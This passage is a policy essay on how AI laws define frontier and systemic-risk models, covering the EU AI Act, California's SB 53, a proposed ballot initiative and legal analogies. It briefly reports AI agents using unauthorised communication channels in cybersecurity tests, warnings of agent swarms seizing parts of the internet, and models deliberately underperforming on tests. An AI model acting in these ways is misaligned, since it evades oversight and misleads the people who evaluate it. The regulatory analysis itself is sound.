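The Commission can also designate a model, whether or not it has crossed the threshold, on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the panel has 60 independent experts and had held its first meeting by the time enforcement began in August 2026. A provider can ask for reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

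Annex XIII lists seven criteria for the decision:

| Criterion | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | How the developer made the model |
| Quality or size of the training data | How the developer made the model |
| Training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time and energy | How the developer made the model |
| Types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences | What the model handles |
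| Benchmarks and other evaluations, including adaptability, autonomy and access to tools | What the model can do, alone or with tools |
| Impact on the EU market through reach, presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the EU | Reach |
| Number of registered end users | Reach |

The Annex gives no weights and no minimum number of criteria, and Recital 111 calls for "an overall assessment". The method therefore resembles the open tests that American courts use to decide who is an employee, except that the Commission must work from a written list, which it can amend only by adopting a formal legal act.

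Simply counting how many criteria a model meets would give too much weight to size. Training compute depends on the number of parameters and the amount of training data, so the first three criteria are close to being one measurement. A model trained on an unusually large scale would score much higher on all three than an equally skilled small model. The Commission can avoid this by treating the three as a single piece of evidence, which a fixed rule such as "any four of seven" would not allow.

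The list omits several safety-relevant properties, including a model's tendency to deceive, the strength of its safeguards, the developer's security against theft and whether anyone can download the model. According to a law firm's commentary on Mondaq, the Act recognises that release strategies and the possibility of removing safeguards influence systemic risk. Officials might consider some of the omitted properties as part of a model's evaluations, but the Annex doesn't require them to.

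### Capability without reach, and reach without capability

The same commentary discusses Claude Mythos, which Anthropic at first offered only to selected partners because the model was good at finding flaws in software. Such a model would rank very high on evaluations but have very few users. A mediocre chatbot built into thousands of companies' products would be the opposite case. Anthropic's model could help a few people do great damage, while a fault in the chatbot could cause small harms to many people at once.

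Article 51 seems to cover both, since it refers to equivalent capabilities *or* an equivalent impact. The European Commission likewise accepts in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that some models behind the state of the art may pose systemic risks through reach, scalability or scaffolding (the software that a developer builds around a model). The Commission's research centre has since published *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (2025), an external study by Röttger, Hovy and colleagues.

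But the Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. In its guidelines, the Commission relies on these words to conclude that a model without such capabilities poses no systemic risk. The provider of the mediocre chatbot could use that reasoning against the Commission. The Commission could answer that Article 51 would hardly mention impact separately if capability were always required. A court might accept that, but the Commission would have a stronger case if it designated a popular model that was also fairly capable.

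Designation cannot cover every dangerous model either, because it applies only to general-purpose models. The Annex mentions biological sequences, but a model that only proposes new proteins would not be general-purpose, so the seven criteria would not apply to it.

### Whether the compute threshold is necessary or sufficient

For a general-purpose model, let *T* mean that training took more than 10^25 operations, *H* that the model has high-impact capabilities on other evidence, *R* that the Commission has accepted a rebuttal, and *D* that the Commission has designated the model. The model is in the category if:

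((*T* or *H*) and not *R*) or *D*

*T* is not necessary, because a model can qualify through *H* or *D*. Nor is it strictly sufficient, because a model with *T* and *R* is out unless the Commission designates it. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model* calls the threshold sufficient but not necessary. That is a fair description of how a model enters the category, but not of whether it stays there. Four invented general-purpose models show the difference:

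| Model | Operations | Position under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| The best of its year | 3 × 10^26 | In, with no realistic chance of a rebuttal |
| Wasteful, and far behind the best | 2 × 10^25 | In, unless the Commission accepts a rebuttal |
| Very efficient, and equal to the best | 5 × 10^24 | In, because of its capabilities |
| Average, with 40,000 business users in the EU | 8 × 10^24 | Out, unless the Commission designates it |

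The efficient model belongs to the category by law, but the Commission may not know that it exists. Article 52 requires notification whenever a model has high-impact capabilities. Until the Commission adopts other triggers, however, the guidelines apply that duty only when a provider crosses the compute threshold or makes certain large modifications to a model that already has such capabilities. The efficient model's provider has done neither, so the Commission, its scientific panel or somebody else would have to notice the model and test it.

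The EU's definition allows for correction both when it covers a harmless model and when it misses a dangerous one, while California's SB 53 allows neither correction. The EU relies on the provider to point out that a harmless model is covered, which the provider has a strong incentive to do, and on the Commission to find dangerous models that aren't covered.

### What the Commission has done so far

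The threshold is still 10^25 operations in the consolidated text of July 2026, although Article 51 requires the European Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission has said it could adjust the number or add more thresholds.

No designation of a model below the threshold is publicly known, nor is any successful rebuttal. The lack of known rebuttals is weak evidence that none has succeeded. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets, but a model whose provider had made a successful rebuttal would not be on that list.

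This is partly because the Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models only on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions with providers and keeps its formal powers in reserve. On 29 August the office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some were about the safety and security of models, and others, sent to more than 30 companies, were about training data and copyright. The requests concerned how companies meet their duties, not which models belong in the category.

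A shortage of staff may also limit the Commission's use of designation. Someone has to investigate each model it designates, work that a compute threshold doesn't require. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the AI Office had 145 employees on the eve of enforcement, 38 of them in its AI safety team. The seven criteria have had no public test, so nobody outside the Commission can yet say how it would weigh a high benchmark score against a small number of users.

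### An indicator for general-purpose models

These rules apply only to general-purpose models. The Act requires such a model to display "significant generality" and to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and both conditions are vague. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission explained that it could not realistically list all the tasks, so it offered an indicator instead. A model should count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or can generate images or video from text.

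The figure of 10^23 operations comes from a recital that treats models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, as general. By the usual formula, a billion-parameter model would need about 17 trillion training tokens to reach 10^23 operations. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes the eight reference models behind the figure, which had 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters and took 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 operations to train.

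Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the draft guidelines had proposed 10^22. The Commission raised the number tenfold after deciding that several of its smaller example models were unrepresentative, because academics and non-profit groups had trained them purely for research. The change therefore came from a judgment about which models the law should cover rather than a discovery about when models become general.

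The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the indicator as "not an absolute rule", and it has exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 operations, although it generates text. Neither is a model that only turns text into speech or writes songs. A chess program trained on that scale does not meet the indicator because it produces none of the listed kinds of output. A model trained with fewer than 10^23 operations still qualifies if it can do a wide range of tasks.

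Exceeding 10^23 operations is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient, and the indicator works as evidence that a model meets the Act's own conditions. This is a good way to use a proxy, because a company whose model is far from the boundary gets a quick answer, and the speech transcriber doesn't take on duties just because its training used a lot of computation. It also leaves some companies to judge "significant generality" for themselves. Many models are involved. In July 2025, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cited Epoch AI's count of at least 201 models above 10^23 operations and another 126 that might be.

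The guidelines are less flexible about modified models. A company that fine-tunes somebody else's general-purpose model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25. Fine-tuning a downloaded model to stop refusing dangerous requests takes a tiny fraction of this, so whoever did it would not take on a provider's duties, no matter how much more dangerous the model became. The Commission wanted to spare the many businesses that adapt models for ordinary purposes, but it could have added a second test, based on whether the change removes safeguards, and still spared nearly all of them.

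### Definitions relative to the state of the art

Some definitions outside the law rely on comparison with other models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, described frontier models at its launch as large-scale models that exceed the capabilities of "the most advanced existing models" and can perform a wide variety of tasks. Taken literally, this excludes the second-best model, and it stops covering the best one on release, because that model is then an existing model. The Forum presumably didn't intend this, and the flaw matters little in an announcement, but a statute with the same wording would leave companies unable to tell when their duties ended.

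The AI Act avoids the problem with the word "match". *Frontier AI Auditing* avoids it by allowing a model to be up to a year behind the best. Let *S* be a model's score on a broad set of tests and *F*(*t*) the best score that any model has reached by time *t*, measured in years. The model is at the frontier when:

*S* ≥ *F*(*t* − 1)

Suppose the best score is 60 at the start of 2026, 75 a year later and 78 a year after that. At the start of 2027 a model needs 60 points to qualify, so it can be 15 points behind the leader. At the start of 2028 it needs 75, so it can be only 3 points behind. The category therefore covers a wider range of ability when progress is fast. This suits a regulator who worries about unfamiliar models, because fast progress produces more of them. An unchanged model with 70 points qualifies at the start of 2027 but no longer does at the start of 2028.

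The paper bases its definition on capabilities rather than compute or spending because capabilities are more directly related to risk. It concentrates on the newest models because people understand them least. A model should therefore eventually leave the category. After a year or two of public use, researchers know a good deal about what it can do, and companies have had time to repair the weaknesses it can exploit.

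For other dangers, a moving standard is a mistake. If a model can give a novice working instructions for making a pathogen, those instructions remain just as useful after a better model is released. A law against that danger needs an absolute standard, such as a minimum score on tests of biological skill, and should cover every model that meets it, however old. A legislature could use a relative definition for duties to test and report, and an absolute one for duties to keep particular skills from people who would misuse them.

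Relative definitions also require someone to know how capable the most advanced models are. Companies use some of their best models internally for months before releasing them, or never release them. If the definition counts secret models, a competitor cannot tell how far behind its own models are. If it counts only released models, it will leave out the most advanced ones until their release.

### A Californian counting rule

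The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (Oldham, 2026), a proposed ballot initiative, would have put a counting rule for AI developers into law. Alexander Oldham, a private citizen, sent the text to the state's attorney general in January 2026 as initiative 25-0034, amendment 1. To be a "Frontier AI Company" under its definition, a company must do substantial frontier research in California, be large, and develop or control a system above a "Frontier Capability Threshold".

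A company is large enough if it meets at least two of these six criteria:

- a market value above $10 billion, with AI a substantial part of the business
- more than $1 billion raised for AI development
- more than $500 million a year spent on AI research and development
- more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI products
- training of an AI system with more than 10^26 operations
- more than 500 employees working on AI

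Of the 64 possible combinations of meeting or failing six criteria, 57 meet at least two and so satisfy the rule. The research company from an earlier example, with $4 billion from investors and nothing to sell, could qualify on its fundraising and spending, whereas SB 53 would not treat it as a large developer because it lacks the revenue. The advantage of a counting rule is that a company cannot avoid it because of a single low figure, such as revenue.

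Many of the 57 combinations would cover the same companies, because five of the six criteria measure the size of the business. A company with 500 AI researchers, for example, will nearly always spend $500 million a year on research. Most leading developers would meet almost all the criteria, so the rule would matter mainly for unusual companies, such as one that is rich but secretive about its compute.

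The capability requirement is more interesting. A new state commission would set the threshold by regulation, after considering six kinds of evidence that include autonomy, compute used in training and in operation, and observed effects on jobs and safety. It would have to publish its tests before applying them to any company and review the threshold at least once a year. Companies could challenge the result in court for failing to give fair notice. Until the commission acted, a system would need to meet one of three tests:

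- more than 10^26 operations in training
- passing scores in at least three of five professional exams, for lawyers, doctors, accountants, engineers and financial analysts
- more than 48 hours of autonomous work on complex tasks

Capability tests can become outdated. Language models were already passing versions of the American bar and medical exams in 2023, so this test would probably now cover many systems far behind the frontier. Professional exams are also an odd way to measure danger. They fit the initiative's concern with lost jobs, but a model can be expert in accounting without knowing how to break into a power station. The size requirement would have excluded most harmless models.

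The initiative also excludes a system from its main category if the developer has released the system's parameters under an open licence, although the developer would have to assess the release first. There is no sign that the measure became law. Oldham's filing was an early step. Supporters of a Californian initiative must then collect several hundred thousand signatures to put it to the voters.

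### Depression: a count with a required core

The best-known counting rule of this kind is the definition of major depression in the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. A diagnosis requires at least five of nine symptoms during the same two weeks, and at least one must be depressed mood or a loss of interest or pleasure. The other seven are changes in weight or appetite, disturbed sleep, restlessness or slowness, fatigue, feelings of worthlessness or guilt, poor concentration, and thoughts of death.

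The number of qualifying combinations is easy to work out. There are 126 ways to have exactly five of the nine symptoms, 84 to have six, 36 to have seven, 9 to have eight and 1 to have all of them:

126 + 84 + 36 + 9 + 1 = 256

Some of these contain neither core symptom. They use only the other seven, from which there are 21 ways to choose five, 7 to choose six and 1 to choose all seven:

21 + 7 + 1 = 29

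That leaves 256 − 29 = 227 combinations. Two patients with the same diagnosis may share only one symptom. One might have depressed mood, poor sleep, fatigue, guilt and poor appetite, while the other might have loss of interest, restlessness, poor concentration, thoughts of death and poor sleep.

The 29 excluded combinations are the useful part for legislators. Someone who sleeps badly, eats little, is tired and restless and can't concentrate has five symptoms, but the cause may be a new baby. The core requirement excludes that person without requiring any one symptom of everybody. A law on dangerous models could likewise require at least four of eight properties, such as high autonomy, many users and availability for download, with at least one of the four being a high score on tests of either hacking or biological skill. A popular, freely available model with neither skill would then not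 be covered, however many of the other properties it had.

The manual adds conditions that every patient must meet. For example, the symptoms must cause significant distress or impairment and must not be the effect of a drug or another illness. The definition is therefore a short strict list that includes a cluster, as in Oldham.

### Employment: exceptions to the strict test

California moved in the opposite direction in *Dynamex*, when its Supreme Court replaced an open test of employee status with the ABC test. The state's courts had relied mainly on the factors in *Borello*, a 1989 case about cucumber harvesters. The Supreme Court made the change partly because businesses and workers found it hard to predict how a court would weigh so many factors.

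In 2019, the legislature extended the ABC test to more of the state's employment law through a statute known as AB 5, which exempted many occupations, including doctors, lawyers and estate agents. Musicians and freelance writers complained that they were losing work because of the test, and legislators added or widened exemptions for them in 2020. That November, voters approved Proposition 22, a measure backed by Uber and Lyft that let app-based drivers remain contractors under certain conditions.

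The *Borello* factors apply again to many of the exempt occupations. The strict test settled many ordinary cases, but the courts and the legislature continued to weigh the difficult ones, and well-organised groups were more successful than others at winning exemptions from the legislature. Legislators who adopt a strict definition of a frontier model should expect similar requests for exemptions from universities, small companies and developers of open models, and would benefit from deciding in advance which reasons they will accept.

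### Drug analogues: similar in what respect

In the early 1980s, American chemists were selling drugs that differed from banned ones by a few atoms and so did not appear on the government's lists. Congress responded in 1986 with the Federal Analogue Act. The law treats a substance as a banned drug if it is an "analogue" of a drug in one of the two most restricted categories and is meant for human consumption.

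The definition has three parts. The first is a chemical structure "substantially similar" to that of a listed drug. The second is a substantially similar or stronger effect on the nervous system, and the third is that the seller claims or intends such an effect. The grammar leaves it unclear how the parts combine. Most courts require the first part and at least one of the other two, because otherwise the law could cover coffee sold as a substitute for a banned stimulant.

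Chemists have no agreed measure of how similar two molecules are. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal court in Colorado heard experts disagree about whether a drug called AET resembled two banned hallucinogens, and held that the definition was too vague to apply to it. Other courts have usually upheld the law. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that the defendant either knew the substance was controlled or knew the features that made it an analogue. This requirement protects people who break the law by accident.

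AI developers, like drug makers, can change a product just enough to escape a precise rule, so a legislature might cover any model "substantially similar" to one above the compute threshold. The drug cases suggest that such a clause must specify how the models have to be similar, and that it should not copy drug law by requiring both similar construction and similar effects. A distilled model can do much the same things as its teacher with a different architecture and a hundredth of the training compute, so that test would miss it. For models, similar performance on named tests of dangerous skills should be enough for the clause to apply.

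## What each kind of definition costs in certainty, evasion and revision

A cluster definition of dangerous models would make different mistakes from a strict one. To compare them, suppose a legislature wrote a closed counting rule with the same purpose as California's SB 53, which is to reduce the risk of catastrophes. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill, gives its measure of a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The invented rule covers any model that has at least three of these five properties when testers switch off its safeguards:

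- its training took more than 10^25 operations
- it scores at least as well on a named set of general tests as the best released model of a year earlier
- it passes a named test of skill at either hacking or making biological weapons
- it can complete, without help, tasks that take a skilled person eight hours
- anyone can download it, or more than a million people use it

| Invented case | SB 53 | EU systemic-risk category | 3-of-5 rule |
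|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled model: 5 × 10^24 operations, as capable as the best models, free to download | Out | In, because of its capabilities | In, with four properties |
| Outdated model: 2 × 10^26 operations, now far behind the best, free to download | In | In, unless the Commission accepts a rebuttal | Out, with two |
| Narrow biological model: 6 × 10^20 operations, able to help a specialist make a virus more harmful, free to download | Out | Out | Out, with two |
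| One model of 3 × 10^26 operations, offered to the public with filters and to a few security firms without them | Both versions in | Both versions in | Both in, with five and four |
| A thousand copies of a mediocre, widely used model of 8 × 10^24 operations, working together | Out | Out, unless the Commission designates the model | Unclear |

SB 53's worst error is that it excludes the distilled model, which could help an attacker as much as a model trained with far more compute. Even if a frontier developer made it, the law would only encourage the company to report safety incidents involving it, because the duty to report applies only to frontier models. The EU's definition covers the distilled model, but the Commission has to find it first. The 3-of-5 rule covers it however it was trained, provided somebody runs the tests.

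SB 53 errs in the other direction on the outdated model by still covering it, but the added burden is small. A developer publishes a report only when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, so an old model that nobody changes creates little work. Its developer remains a frontier developer indefinitely, however, because SB 53's definition includes anyone who "has trained" such a model. The 3-of-5 rule no longer covers the model because it doesn't meet the tests for dangerous skills. If it could still help someone make a pathogen, it would have three of the five properties, and the rule would rightly still cover it.

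All three definitions miss the biological model. The SB 53 and EU definitions cover only general-purpose models. The 3-of-5 rule doesn't have that limit, but it requires three properties when a single dangerous skill may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Lowering the requirement to two would also cover the harmless outdated model, so narrow models need a separate category.

All three definitions treat the filtered and unfiltered versions alike and leave it to the law's duties to address the filters. The 3-of-5 rule does so only because testers switch the safeguards off. If they left them on, a model with exactly three properties might fail the skills test and fall outside the law.

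Copies of a model are the hardest case because a group of them may manage an attack that a single copy cannot, but copying takes no training, so the group has the same training compute as one copy. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that AI agents had used unauthorised communication channels during cybersecurity tests, and a warning by Anthropic's Dario Amodei about swarms of agents that could take control of large parts of the internet. If a law counted the original training run again for every copy, 13 copies of this model would pass 10^26, and nearly every popular model would become a frontier model.

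Under the 3-of-5 rule, one copy has two of the five properties, because it is widely used and can work alone for eight hours. A thousand copies together might also pass the hacking test, which would give them the third property they need to meet the definition. The rule doesn't specify whether testers should examine one copy or a group. This kind of gap, called open texture, arises as easily in a cluster definition as in a strict one. The drafters could fix it by adding a sentence, but only once they had thought of the problem.

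### How often somebody has to decide

In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguished rules from standards by when someone decides what the law requires. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, because the legislature sets the limit before anyone drives. A ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard, because a court decides afterwards what speed was excessive.

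A rule costs more to write, since somebody has to study roads and accidents to choose the number. A standard costs more to apply, since drivers, police and courts have to work out what it means each time. In outline:

total cost = cost of writing + (number of decisions × cost of each decision)

A rule therefore saves money when people must apply it often to similar cases. A standard may be cheaper when cases are rare and varied, because nobody pays to settle questions that never arise.

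Kaplow's distinction between rules and standards is different from the one between strict and cluster definitions. SB 53's threshold is a strict definition and a rule. The EU's definition of an AI system is also strict, but the word "infers" works more like a standard. The 3-of-5 definition and the Commission's seven criteria for designating a model are both clusters, but the first is a rule and the second is a standard.

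Suppose that writing and applying definitions of a dangerous model had these costs:

| Definition | Writing | Each decision | Total for 30 models | Total for 235 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | $10 million | $20,000 | $10.6 million | $14.7 million |
| 3-of-5 rule | $15 million | $100,000 | $18 million | $38.5 million |
| Open list of factors | $1 million | $200,000 | $7 million | $48 million |

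The figures are invented, but the two model counts are close to Epoch AI's median projections for the number of models trained with more than 10^26 operations by 2027 and by 2030. With 30 models, the open list is cheapest. The compute threshold becomes cheaper than the list at 50 models. The 3-of-5 rule is never cheapest, because its drafters have to choose five measures instead of one and each model needs several tests. Its extra cost is justified only if it classifies models better than the other definitions do.

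There are far more AI systems than frontier models. Suppose developers have to classify 100,000 AI systems, and each decision costs $100 under a rule and $2,000 under a standard. If the rule cost as much to write as the threshold, and the standard as much as the open list, the rule would cost $20 million in total and the standard $201 million.

On this reasoning, legislators have done roughly the opposite of what would keep costs down. American states use a precise number to define a few dozen frontier models, whose developers employ lawyers and could afford case-by-case decisions. The EU uses the vague concept of inference to cover a huge number of systems, many of them made by small firms. Its list of high-risk uses reduces the expense, because most developers can tell from it that they have no duties, without having to decide whether their software is AI.

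These sums include only the cost of classifying models, not the harm from classifying them wrongly, which for frontier models could be much larger. With 235 models, the open list costs $33.3 million more than the threshold, which would be worth it if the list reduced the chance of a billion-dollar accident by 3.4 percentage points. The sums also include the cost of writing each definition only once. If the legislature had to research and write a new compute threshold five times, the threshold would cost $54.7 million for 235 models, more than the open list.

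Two other effects are harder to estimate. Kaplow argued that people are more likely to learn a law, and so obey it, if they can easily find out what it means, which favours the compute threshold. However, a standard can become easier to apply as courts publish decisions that later courts follow. With only a few models a year, each built differently from the last, such precedents may accumulate too slowly to help.

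### Fair notice

American constitutional law requires criminal and regulatory laws to give people fair notice of what they forbid or require. The Supreme Court explained in *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972) that vague laws can trap innocent people who had no warning, and that they leave police, judges and juries to decide basic policy case by case.

Courts are more tolerant of vague laws that regulate business. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld a town's requirement that shops get a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. It did so partly because businesses can be expected to look up the relevant law and ask officials to clarify it. An AI company that spends $100 million on a training run can afford to do both. A vague definition of a frontier model might therefore be constitutional, though it could still be a bad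 definition.

Compute thresholds give excellent notice because developers can estimate in advance how much compute they will use. The 3-of-5 rule gives partial notice, which lets companies plan but not be certain. A company that plans to use 2 × 10^25 operations and let anyone download the model knows that the model will have two of the five properties. The law will cover the model if it also has at least one of the other three, which the company can't measure until the model exists. If each of those three has an even and independent chance of being present, the probability of coverage is 1 − 0.5^3, or 87.5 per cent. A model with neither of the first two properties is covered only if it has all three of the others, and the probability of that is 12.5 per cent.

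An open list gives even less notice, but a procedure can make up for some of the uncertainty. When the Commission uses its seven criteria to designate a model below the compute threshold, the provider learns of this from the decision. A law can tie penalties to conduct after such a decision, so that a company is never penalized for having guessed wrongly. This protection shifts risk to the public, because the model may already be in use while officials are deciding.

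Notice also matters when regulators change their policies. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside the broadcasting regulator's findings against two networks because the regulator had adopted a stricter policy on brief swearing and nudity only after the programmes aired. A regulator that changed how developers must count operations would have similar trouble punishing a company for a run counted by the old method.

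### Unequal treatment by officials

An official applying an open list of criteria can treat two similar companies differently by stressing the number of users in one case and a test score in the other. For political reasons, the official might designate the model of a company that had criticised the government but not a rival's, and each decision could look reasonable on its own. Requiring the regulator to publish its reasons would make such differences easier to detect, and an appeal to a court would let the company challenge them.

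Strict rules leave less room for favouritism once they are in force, but legislators can still favour some groups when writing them, as the many exemptions from California's test for employees show. Strict rules can also treat similar models differently even when applied impartially. If two equally dangerous models took 9 × 10^25 and 1.1 × 10^26 operations to train, SB 53 covers only the second.

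A counting rule also has an advantage when honest officials make mistakes. Suppose officials judge each of five properties correctly 90 per cent of the time, their errors are independent, and a model has all five properties. They would recognise the model 99 per cent of the time under the 3-of-5 rule, but only 59 per cent of the time (0.9^5) under a strict definition requiring all five, because one wrong judgment would exclude it.

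The advantage disappears for borderline models. If a model has exactly three of the five properties, officials applying the 3-of-5 rule would cover it about 78 per cent of the time. That is worse than a single-property definition that they apply correctly 90 per cent of the time. A training-compute threshold is better than either when the records are honest and the model is not very close to the threshold, because officials then have almost nothing to judge.

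### Evasion

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A developer, for example, has no reason to distort its count of operations until a law attaches duties to that count. The paper adds that definitions built on layers of proxies are especially likely to become disconnected from their purpose.

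Companies often stop just short of a legal threshold. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found that the number of French firms drops sharply at 50 workers, the size at which many employment duties begin. An AI developer's incentive to stay below a threshold depends on how far above it the developer wants to go. A company planning a run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations could cut it by 5 per cent, fall outside SB 53's category and lose hardly any performance. A company planning 10^27 would have to cut its run by 90 per cent, then either accept the lost performance or rely on methods such as distillation to recover it.

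A company can escape a strict definition with several required elements by changing whichever element is easiest to change. For example, the American export controls on AI chips of October 2022 applied only to chips that exceeded both a limit on processing speed and a limit on the speed of exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia lawfully sold Chinese customers a version of its A100 chip with the same processing speed but slower data exchange. A year later, the government removed the data-exchange limit from the definition.

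Escaping a counting rule usually takes more changes than escaping a strict definition. If a model has *m* properties and the law requires *k*, the developer has to remove *m* − *k* + 1 of them. The distilled model in the table has four properties, so its developer would have to remove two to escape the 3-of-5 rule. It could withdraw the free download, but it would also have to remove the model's general ability, dangerous skill or capacity for long independent work.

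Some changes that developers might make to avoid the law would make their models safer. Leaving biological weapons research out of the training data would do so, but training with 9.9 × 10^25 operations instead of 10^26 would not. A good definition therefore includes properties that a developer can remove from a model only by making it less dangerous.

Developers may be able to evade tests too, by making a model perform worse on them than it does in use. Penalties for deception and independent testers with full access make this harder. SB 53 already prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's frontier models, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. But the prohibition applies only to frontier developers, so it doesn't deter a company that claims not to be one.

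An open list is the hardest kind of definition to evade, because officials can consider changes that nobody foresaw and any signs that a company made them only to escape the law. Lawmakers can add some of this flexibility to a strict definition. Since 2010, the American tax code has disregarded certain transactions unless they change a taxpayer's economic position and have a substantial purpose other than saving federal income tax. An AI law could likewise treat several training runs as one if a developer had no substantial reason for dividing them other than staying below the threshold. This would make the law's application less certain, since a company with ordinary technical reasons for dividing its runs might have to prove them.

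### When desktop computers became supercomputers

The United States has tried before to regulate powerful computers with a numerical threshold. During and after the Cold War, it restricted exports of fast computers that could help other countries design weapons or break codes. The Department of Commerce rated machines in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. In the early 1990s, a machine counted as a supercomputer at 195 MTOPS, and in 1994 the government raised the threshold to 1,500.

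From 1996, exporters needed a licence to sell computers above 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers in about 50 countries, including China, India and Russia. In 1997, Congress required exporters to notify the government before selling any computer above that threshold to those countries. It also made the threshold harder to raise by requiring the president to report to Congress and then wait 180 days.

Ordinary computers soon reached the limit. President Clinton announced in July 1999 that it would rise to 6,500 MTOPS, but the waiting period had not ended when Apple launched the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, at the end of August. The old limit still applied to the G4, and Apple used this in a television advertisement that showed the computer surrounded by tanks. By January 2002, after four more increases, the limit was 190,000 MTOPS, 95 times what it had been six years earlier.

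Raising the threshold did not solve the problem. The General Accounting Office, which audited the government for Congress, concluded in December 2000 that controls on individual machines were ineffective because a country could link many weaker computers and get much the same result. In 2006 the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with a different measure of speed.

Compute thresholds for AI share two weaknesses with these controls. A fixed number falls behind the technology, and many small things can do the work of one large thing, as with the thousand copies. But compute thresholds may need revising in the opposite direction. The government had good reason to raise the limit for computers once ordinary shops around the world sold fast desktop machines, because controlling them then achieved little. Efficiency gains in AI training can allow a dangerous capability to appear below the threshold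 while it is still rare. The threshold may then need to be lowered, which an official with the power only to raise it could not do.

### Agencies that define terms after Loper Bright

Legislatures can let an agency keep a definition up to date. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that agencies can usually act faster than legislators and have more technical expertise, while a statute has more democratic legitimacy and gives companies fewer grounds for a challenge. A common compromise is a general definition in the statute and a more detailed one in a regulation. Starting in 2027, California's vetoed SB 1047 would have let a state agency replace the compute threshold but not the cost floor.

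A federal agency now has less freedom to do this by interpretation. Under *Chevron* (1984), courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if they would have read it differently. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still find an agency's view persuasive, particularly when it rests on expertise.

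Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still give an agency the power to define a term. The court then checks that the agency stayed within that power and gave sound reasons.

If a statute covered "highly capable models that pose serious risks" without further detail, and the Department of Commerce interpreted the phrase to mean models above 10^25 operations, a company could sue, and a court would be unlikely to find that number in those words. The same number would have a much better chance of surviving a challenge if the statute instead covered models above "a threshold that the Secretary sets by regulation" and listed what the Secretary must consider. Congress can therefore still use open definitions, but it has to state clearly who may fill them in.

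Even a clear grant of power may not support a very large change. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political significance. Lowering a threshold from 10^26 to 10^23 might be such a decision because it could bring in hundreds of models, but lowering it to 9 × 10^25 would hardly qualify.

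*Loper Bright* concerns federal agencies. California's courts already interpreted state statutes independently, and since *Yamaha Corp. v. State Board of Equalization* (1998) they have given an agency's reading more or less weight depending on the circumstances.

### Revising SB 53

An earlier version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal of this power among the changes that legislators made to address opponents' concerns. SB 53 instead relies on a yearly review by the Department of Technology, whose first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. Only the legislature can adopt them, and an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028, a year after that deadline.

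The California Department of Technology says it must consider whether "frontier model" still applies to models at the frontier of AI development, and whether "large frontier developer" still applies to well-resourced companies. It should prefer simple definitions that let developers determine early whether they are covered and let outsiders verify it. It must also consult interested groups and follow any federal definition consistent with SB 53's purposes.

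The preferences for early, simple and verifiable definitions conflict, as a comparison of possible bases shows:

| Basis | Known before training | Simple | Outsiders can verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, by estimate | Mostly | Rarely |
| Company revenue | Mostly | Yes | Yes, where accounts are public |
| Tests of dangerous skills | No | No | Yes, with access to the model |
| The 3-of-5 rule | Partly | No | Partly |

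Revenue best satisfies the three preferences, although it is a poor guide to what a model can do. The preferences concern how a definition is administered, so a definition does no better on them by finding more of the dangerous models. The department could still recommend a capability test by citing SB 53's general purposes or new scientific evidence, but it would have to justify the delay and complexity.

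A law meant to cover only models "at the frontier" has to raise its threshold as the largest training runs grow, whereas one meant to cover every model that could cause a catastrophe may have to lower it. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say that deciding which companies the law should cover is one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

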